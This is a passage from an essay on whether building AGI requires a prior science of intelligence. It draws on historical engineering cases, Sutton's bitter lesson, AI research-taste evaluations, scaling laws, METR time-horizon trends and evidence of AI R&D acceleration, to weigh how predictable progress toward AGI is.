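The Wright brothers started with better information than Newcomen had. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had published tables of measurements, and engineers had a standard formula for lift:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

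The coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. The Wrights' gliders of 1900 and 1901 disappointed them, and the second produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. On the way home in August 1901, Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew a little over two years later. Wilbur said in a 1908 speech that the experience had made him distrust himself and avoid all predictions.

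In between, they made their own measurements. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel from a six-foot wooden box, with a fan at one end and a balance made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. They tried up to two hundred miniature wings and carefully measured almost fifty of them at a series of angles. They found that long, narrow wings work better than short, broad ones, and that the accepted value of k, 0.005, was much too high. They put it at about 0.0033.

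For a wing of 300 square feet at 25 miles per hour, with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the old constant gives a lift of 0.005 × 300 × 625 × 0.5, or 469 pounds. The new one gives 309 pounds, which might not be enough to lift the machine and its pilot.

The glider they designed from these measurements flew well in 1902. They used the same tables to design propellers, treating them as wings that move in a circle, and calculated that a powered machine would need an engine of about eight horsepower. They built an engine that gave twelve, and flew in December 1903. They still had no theory of why a wing produces lift. Martin Kutta published an important part of such a theory in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowski published a more general version in 1906. Ludwig Prandtl's theory of real wings, which explains why long, narrow wings do better, followed at the end of the First World War. Lilienthal's gliders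 had helped to interest Kutta in the problem, which again fits LeCun's account of why theorists take up a problem.

An earlier theory had misled people. Isaac Newton's work suggested a rule in which the force on a tilted plate grows with the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. At the small angles that wings use, this gives a tiny force, so anyone who trusted the rule had good reason to think that flight was hopeless. Experimenters found forces closer to those given by a rule that uses the sine itself, which at 5 degrees gives more than eleven times as much force.

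The wind tunnel is an alternative to both theory and blind trial. Blind trial means building a complete machine, seeing whether it works, and guessing what to change. The Wrights measured how lift depends on shape and angle, so they could calculate how a machine would perform before they built it. John Smeaton had done something similar with steam engines around 1770. He ran well over a hundred tests on a small Newcomen engine, changing one thing at a time, and then designed a large one that did over 50% more work per bushel of coal than a typical engine of the day. Neither the Wrights nor Smeaton could explain their results from general principles, but they could use them to estimate performance in advance, which is enough for engineering in the sense used here.

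This is probably the best argument for doing without a theory. The contrast between Wilbur's prediction of fifty years and the calculation of eight horsepower suggests that a few months of careful measurement can make a project far more predictable. But the conditions were favorable. The Wrights knew which quantities mattered, because earlier experimenters had already separated lift from drag, and a small wing in a tunnel behaved enough like a large one in the air for the results to be useful. Their measurements still did not cover everything. The 1902 glider sometimes slid sideways into the ground in a turn, and they solved that by trying a movable tail.

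AI developers can also measure small systems and calculate at least the loss of larger ones. It is less clear what they should measure for general intelligence.

### Waiting for a science of the mind

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves took nearly the opposite view to LeCun's. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence so completely by about 2045 that nobody could predict what would follow. Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough, because people would also have to write the software, and to do that they would first have to understand human cognition scientifically. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that scientific progress in "understanding every facet of the human brain" would have to accelerate massively to meet Kurzweil's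 timeline.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument. Developers could get the necessary software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought all of these unlikely by 2045. They expected brain science to run into a "complexity brake", meaning that the more researchers understand, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Duplicating a brain would require much of the same knowledge, since a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. AI research seemed far from creating an equivalent from scratch, and they expected the same brake to slow it down. AI Impacts objected that they gave no measure of how fast either field was moving, and without one, nobody can tell whether slow progress will reach a distant goal by 2045.

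Developers have since made a lot of progress from scratch by training language models, including on tasks such as mathematics and programming, though nobody had a detailed science of cognition. Hall and Myers (2026) note in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that these models write most kinds of software and are solving extremely hard open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate.

Allen and Greaves could still technically be right, since those who think AGI has not arrived can say that the remaining steps need the missing science. But Allen and Greaves expected its absence to hold software back much earlier. Their mistake seems to have been assuming that developers would have to write the abilities into the program, and so would need to know how those abilities work, when developers write only the training procedure.

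Brain science did contribute to neural networks, which began in the 1940s as a simplified model of nerve cells. LeCun's networks for recognizing images also borrowed from studies of how animals see. As Newcomen probably did with the barometer, the inventors took a useful idea from science long before anyone had a full theory.

Steven Byrnes, who thinks AGI will probably use some of the brain's methods, gives another reason not to wait. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that people confuse understanding what a brain circuit achieves, and why that is useful, with understanding how its neurons achieve it. He thinks the second task may be hopeless.

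His best example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach of lobsters and crabs. Researchers have its complete wiring diagram, but after decades of work they still cannot fully explain how it operates. The cluster only produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer can do in a single line of code. Evolution does not select for mechanisms that are easy to follow. Byrnes compares the cluster to an electronic circuit that the researcher Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 by artificial selection. The circuit had just 37 logic gates, and it used them in such odd ways that it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips.

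Byrnes concludes from this that the main principles of human intelligence may be much easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a worm with a hundred neurons. The worm's neurons may do many small things that matter only in rare situations, and no one has a list of them, whereas human intelligence is a known target that includes holding conversations and inventing technology. He thinks his conclusion applies especially to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which he sees as a fairly uniform learning machine. A developer would have to build only the learning algorithm, not understand everything a trained brain contains. Byrnes admits that his view rests partly on a gut feeling and that many neuroscientists who know more than he does disagree.

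The argument is strong against the claim that AGI needs a full account of the brain. It is weaker support for the idea that AGI needs no science at all, because Byrnes still expects developers to understand what the neocortex does and why. The lobster example also makes that understanding look easier to reach than it is. A programmer can replace the thirty neurons because a steady rhythm is easy to define exactly. People can recognize a good conversation, but nobody has defined one precisely enough to program it.

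### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, thinks developers should not try to build their own understanding of a task into a system. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that relied on this built-in understanding.

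In chess, most researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go twenty years later with AlphaGo. In the 1970s, some speech recognition programs contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation. In computer vision, researchers once designed programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but modern networks learn what to look for.

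Sutton sees the same pattern in each case. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who scales up search or learning. He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power and can do better only by being clever. Over a longer period, that amount grows enormously, and methods that can use it do best. He concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that developers should build in only methods that let a machine discover them.

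If Sutton is right, a science of intelligence that described how people think about space, objects or other people would be a poor guide to AGI, even if it were entirely true. A theory of learning could still be very useful, because researchers still have to find the general methods. Modern vision networks also keep a little built-in structure, as he acknowledges. For example, they treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

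The lesson also gives little help in choosing a method. Many people cite it as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton doubts that doing so follows it. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he says that language models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel replies that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton concedes that nothing rules this out in principle, but says that in practice such compromises have always turned out badly.

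Two people who both accept the bitter lesson can disagree about whether the most expensive research program in the field follows or violates it. To settle the question, they would need to know what a given method can learn with a thousand times more computation, which they cannot determine from Sutton's historical cases. A general method won in each of those cases, so finding out how often such methods win would also require counting the ones that researchers scaled up without success.

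Sutton isn't against trying to understand intelligence, either. He tells Patel that someone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence.

### Letting a machine choose the experiments

Trial and error is expensive partly because people have to decide what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested in *TasteVal* whether AI can make those decisions. They set eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single graphics processor for up to 40 hours of computing time. They also paid 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

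Their measure is a ratio of computing times. If the best human attempt takes 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it typically needed about 43% of the experts' computing time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be small or very large. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, most of which was presumably their pay. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

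None of this required a new theory of learning, so search can clearly become more efficient without one. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments. They compared the models with a crude guess that the next score will equal the last one, and with the best accuracy that random variation between runs allows. The latest models are about halfway between the two. Such predictions do part of the job of a theory, since nobody needs to run an experiment if they already know the result. But a developer does not learn from a correct prediction why it is correct, and cannot easily tell whether it will hold for a very different design.

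The models did not invent anything, though. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI system to label 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most were well-tuned standard methods or combinations of known ones. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so these problems may not require any. The problems also had a clear scoring method. When the researchers hid it on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

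The models also did not have to choose which problem to work on. Other researchers have tested that skill separately, and models did less well at it. Hall and Myers asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics and had graders compare the proposals blind with published work by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. Graders usually preferred the research designs of the 2026 models to Snyder's but mostly found Snyder's questions more valuable. However, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good, so it is hard to say how far behind the models are.

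Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The agents often picked the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approach. To test whether the different ideas were better, experts rated a sample without knowing who had written each one, and they gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best current models might do better.

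Skill at choosing AI experiments also doesn't seem to carry over easily to laboratory biology. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real biology projects and asked them what to do next. The best agents, including Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions.

Faster search would shorten the route to AGI more than it would make the route predictable. In the earlier example of 1,000 designs, testing them 2.3 times as fast would cut the average wait from 500 weeks to about 218, but the longest likely search would still take 19 times as long as the shortest likely one. If the speed of testing doubles every few months, any estimate of how long the search will take also soon goes out of date.

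### Where the science did come first

LeCun wrote "almost always", and there are clear exceptions. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* is otherwise sympathetic to LeCun, and adds that people built ships for thousands of years before they had equations for the flow of water, but it gives satellite navigation as an exception. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, clocks on the satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels about seven miles in that time, so positions would drift by about seven miles a day without a correction. Engineers knew this before they launched the system, but they could also have noticed the drift after launch and corrected it, so the theory was useful here but not indispensable.

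Rudolf Diesel relied more heavily on theory. In the early 1890s he set out to design an engine that would come as close as possible to Carnot's limit, and concluded that it should compress air until the air was hot enough to ignite the fuel. Advocates of a science of intelligence have this kind of theory-led design in mind, and here it succeeded. But Diesel had to give up part of his original plan and needed about four years of difficult development. In 1897 the engine reached an efficiency of about 26%, much better than steam engines of the time but far below the roughly 73% he had first calculated.

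LeCun's own examples also look different if one asks what science came before each machine as well as what came after:

| Machine | Theory that came later | Science that came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Kepler's account of how its lenses work, 1611 | Little that its makers are known to have used |
| Steam engine, 1712 | Carnot's limit, 1824 | The weight of the air, 1640s |
| Radio, 1890s | Claude Shannon's information theory, 1948 | Maxwell's equations, 1860s |
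| Airplane, 1903 | Prandtl's theory of wings, 1918 | A formula for lift, with a wrong constant |
| Electronic computer, 1940s | Most of computer science | Alan Turing's theory of computation, 1936 |

Radio is LeCun's weakest example, because it grew out of Maxwell's theory. In most of the others, the inventors had some relevant science, and the theory that explains the whole machine came later. The atomic bomb, the moon landing and fusion power all drew on a good deal of science from the start.

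Cryptography may be the most telling exception. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a response to the quarrel between Rahimi and LeCun, likens cryptography before Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy. For centuries people invented ciphers by ingenuity, and other people broke them. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listened to every message. Their method uses a calculation that is easy to do and, as far as they knew, very hard to reverse. It came from mathematics, and it is hard to see how anyone would have found it by tinkering with the older ciphers.

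Tinkering worked for steam engines and gliders because their builders could see quickly whether a change had helped. The designer of a cipher cannot, because an unbreakable cipher looks the same as one that nobody has broken yet. Like the builders of engines and gliders, AI developers can quickly check whether a change has helped a model write working programs or prove theorems. They are closer to the cipher designer's position when they want to know that the model will never fail badly in a situation they did not test.

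## The view that trends predict progress without an explanation

Developers who work by trial and error can't tell which experiment will succeed, but they may still be able to predict how fast they will progress. Similarly, Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses more than two thousand years ago without a theory of gravity or orbits. They kept long records and noticed that lunar eclipses tend to repeat after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days.

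Technology has regularities too, though people have to work to keep them going. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue, and it did for more than 50 years, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts. But in 1975 Moore slowed the predicted pace to a doubling every two years. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies the number by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. So a forecaster could have been right that growth would stay exponential and still have been wrong about the number of components by a factor of 32.

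Chipmakers also planned their research and spending around Moore's prediction, which helped make it come true. Trends in AI are more like the trend in chips than like eclipses, because they continue only while developers keep finding money, machines and ideas.

### Predicting the loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, text and computation. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

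L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The term with N is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the term with D is the extra error from limited text. A, B, α and β are constants that set how large those two errors are and how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

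DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. With about the same amount of computation, DeepMind could train a network a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. It built that model, Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%. The researchers used the formula to improve the design without a theory of why its constants have these values. Theorists have since proposed explanations for such curves, which developers were already using.

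The 2020 paper had recommended that a developer with ten times more computation make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. The 2022 paper recommended increasing both by the same factor, a little over three. So developers who followed the first scaling law built networks that were too large for their training text, even though the law correctly described a smooth trend.

Another problem is that different fits to nearly the same data can give different predictions when extrapolated. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the DeepMind data from a graph in the paper, fitted the same formula again, and estimated the irreducible error at 1.82. Training a network ten times larger than Chinchilla on ten times as much text would take a hundred times as much computation. The original constants predict a loss of 1.81 for this network, while the new ones predict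 1.89. If the new estimate of the irreducible error is right, no network of any size could reach 1.81, because it is below that limit.

These predictions can be very good over shorter ranges. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Developers still use scaling laws to choose the size of a network and the amount of text before starting a large training run.

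In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by their loss after the first stage of training and base shared safety standards on that measure. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that the figures are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

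OpenAI also published the loss for its own models. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and programming during those three years, and thezvi concludes that this was mostly because of what developers did after the first stage of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the pattern in the loss is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. But if the figures are roughly right, someone who had predicted the loss perfectly would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

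### From loss to abilities

A model with a loss of 1.94 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and one with a loss of 1.81 gives it about 16%. You can't tell from either loss whether the model can prove a theorem or fix a program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

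Small, steady improvement on each step of a task can produce a sudden improvement on the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it completes each step 80% of the time, it finishes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). At 90% per step it finishes 35% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time. A developer could have predicted this by measuring single steps, but only if they knew which steps to measure.

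In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) checked how often performance on a task improves predictably as a model's loss falls. They used data from an earlier study, in which researchers had trained models of many sizes and scored them on 46 tasks. Performance improved predictably on 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On other tasks it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the setup, such as measuring the loss on different text, could also change the pattern. All the models had fewer than seven billion weights, so some tasks may have been too hard for them, and larger models might have shown clearer trends.

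Other researchers have done better on tasks they picked in advance. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained small models using about 1% of the computation that two larger models needed. They used the small models to predict the larger models' loss on each task's correct answers, and then used that loss to predict accuracy. Their predictions were within two percentage points of both models' actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, but their errors were larger on the other tests.

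Developers can sometimes forecast an ability if they have a test for it and small models already show some signs of it. Much of ordinary development involves abilities like this. But small models may completely lack some of the abilities that separate today's systems from AGI, and developers can't forecast those in the same way.

### Measuring the length of a task

Forecasters can avoid the loss altogether and extrapolate the abilities themselves. The best-known attempt comes from METR, the evaluation group whose measurement overtook the experts' forecast in the spring of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates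 the chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ᵇ)

The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the system succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is two hours and b is 1, the system completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The system usually works several times faster than the person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it works for two hours.

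*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, which METR tested in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. From there, the best models should have reached about five hours by February 2026 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or about ten hours if it doubled every four. METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and the newsletter Understanding AI gives the range of uncertainty as 5 to 66 hours. The slower forecast is at the bottom of that range and the faster one is well inside it. The trend correctly predicted continued rapid progress, but the measurement was too imprecise to determine the rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes about fifteen months.

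The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The larger collection still had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and by May METR was warning that any horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, and the earlier chart showed the time horizon doubling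 about every four months. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

To turn such a trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that counts as AGI. If that horizon is 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, reaching it from 16 hours would take seven doublings. That is a little over two years if each doubling takes four months, and about four years if each takes seven months. But nobody has shown that a system able to do a year-long programming task could also do nearly everything else people do with their minds. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

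Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart exaggerates what AI can do, even in software. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work is messier. Figures from inside OpenAI show AI completing much shorter tasks than forecasts based on the chart imply, and the length of the tasks it completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from a research group's everyday work, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee.

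METR largely accepts the point about messy work, and has found that AI scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. This is a serious problem for predicting AI's effects on jobs, but less serious for the claim that progress is regular, because a measure can overstate ability by the same factor every year and still give the right doubling time. Naam's figures for June to October suggest that the factor is growing, which would be worse for that claim, but five months is a short period.

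METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Most growth eventually levels off, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data so far can't show when growth will slow. Predicting that requires some idea of what is driving the growth.

### When the slope changes

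Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of ability. The best score on it rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

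A second acceleration may now be under way. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data and interview employees for eleven weeks. METR concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks most of the acceleration now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

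The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. "Twice as fast" also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents the same gain in ability as a point near the bottom, which is unclear.

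Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. The acceleration is probably real, but the figure of two is uncertain.

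Uncertainty about the slope matters enormously for a forecast. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the earlier speed:

| Speed from now on, compared with before | Years to AGI |
|---|---|
| The same | 10 |
| 1.3 times | 7.7 |
| 2 times | 5 |
| 3 times | 3.3 |
| 2 times now, and doubling every year | 2.2 |

METR's range alone therefore spreads the date over more than four years. The last row shows what could happen if better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI. A forecaster can't use the historical trend to choose a row, because this feedback was weak or absent for most of the period the trend covers.

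A total can also grow faster each year when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at 8-fold a year in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at about 10 times. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. This acceleration ends once the faster company accounts for nearly all of the total, but someone who looked only at the total couldn't know that.

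In both cases, forecasters need to know what drives the trend. That is a kind of explanation, but it concerns companies, computers and research staff, and doesn't require a science of intelligence. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computation and data that would slow Anthropic down within twelve months and found no significant ones. It said its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, so even people with unusual access found them hard to assess.

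### How the forecasters did

In October 2026 Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most and predicted a top score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September.

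This is fairly good evidence that people discounted the trends too heavily, but weaker evidence about who will be right next time, because the questions were not independent. One surge in AI progress pushed many of the answers in the same direction, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have scored well.

Forecasts of the acceleration were also low. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration. The top of Greenblatt's range is still just about compatible with METR's estimate.

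Experts and superforecasters gave median dates of 2050 and 2047 for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Similar groups had been too cautious in their forecasts over the previous eighteen months, which is a reason to suspect that these dates are too late. However, the survey's strict definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of how long AI will take to master the last few occupations.

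### Forecasts anchored to the brain

A trend shows how fast something is growing but not how much of it would be enough for artificial general intelligence. Some forecasters have tried to work out that amount from biology, by estimating how much computation a brain performs. They then predict when developers will be able to afford that much. Hans Moravec did this in the 1980s. The most detailed version is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

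One of Cotra's estimates assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches age 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so learning to be an adult takes about 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. Another estimate counts the computation in all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans, which is about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which are based on how much computation developers would need to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

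Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. Computers and brains use power so differently that nobody would have forecast AGI for the year a computer could first draw as much power as a brain. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently. How much computation AGI needs depends on the method, so a forecaster who doesn't know the method can't estimate that amount from the brain.

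Developers have since passed the lower estimate. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight per token, which for Chinchilla is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 6 × 10²³ operations. Google's PaLM, also from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Few people would call either model AGI, which counts against the lower estimate, though Cotra had never relied on it alone. The figure of 10⁴¹ is too far off for anyone to test.

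In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argues that forecasters should pay most attention to computation because it is the input that has changed the most. Over the history of AI, the available computation has grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few. According to figures from Paul Christiano, someone with a modern chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while someone with modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware seems to have mattered more by that measure. But the 1995 programs could not play at a modern level on any realistic computer, so reaching that level required better software.

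The second comparison is closer to forecasting AGI, which involves a level of ability that no program has reached. Yudkowsky's objection seems right about such forecasts. It is much weaker against METR's chart, which compares AI systems with earlier AI systems and doesn't depend on any assumption about the brain. However, the chart alone doesn't show what level of ability would count as AGI.

### Abilities are easier to forecast than methods

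Luke Muehlhauser, who has studied the record of past AI forecasts, argues that it is easier to forecast what AI will be able to do than how it will do it. Recent history fits this well. Someone who extended METR's trend from 2019 would have had a reasonable idea of how long a software task AI could finish in 2026, though they would have guessed too low. They could have done this without foreseeing that developers would turn to reasoning models in 2024. Someone who tracked only the loss from the first stage of training was following one method, and OpenAI's figures suggest that this loss barely changed while progress came from another method.

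Trends in ability hold up better because they combine the results of whatever methods developers find. If one approach stalls and another replaces it, the trend can continue almost unchanged. That may be enough for a government that wants to know what AI will be able to do in two years, but it is little help to a laboratory deciding what to build next. The government may also not realize that it is assuming somebody will find the next method in time.

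## The objection that the missing ideas cannot be listed in advance

A laboratory might try to predict whether the next method will arrive in time by listing the ideas it still lacks and estimating how long each will take. But the list may be incomplete, and nobody can tell that just by reading it.

A known unknown is a gap that researchers can name but cannot yet fill, while an unknown unknown is a gap or obstacle that nobody has thought to list. Chemists met both in the nineteenth century. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table of the elements, and in 1871 he predicted the properties of three elements that belonged in them. Chemists had found all three by 1886. But the table had no gap for argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered in 1894. Mendeleev had left no room for the entire column argon belonged to, the noble gases, and at first he doubted that argon was an element.

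### The gaps that Hassabis names

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has been fairly specific about what AI still lacks. In January 2025 he named reasoning, long-term memory, consistency, and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task into successively smaller ones. He also said AI systems could not yet invent their own scientific hypotheses. In a later interview with the newsletter Big Technology, he said AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" and suggested continual learning, better memory, and better long-term reasoning and planning as candidates. In April 2026, according to StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, he still considered continual learning, long-term reasoning, and some aspects of memory unsolved.

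One critic replied that Hassabis doesn't seem sure he knows the full list of missing ideas, yet expects AGI within a few years. The critic added that researchers have worked on most of the named problems for decades, and guessed that people would give later dates if they had to forecast each problem separately.

Hassabis's dates for AGI don't seem to follow from the list of missing ideas, because the list changed much less than the dates did. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away. That December he said five to ten years (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026), and by October 2026 he said two to three (Mint, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*). He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his more urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

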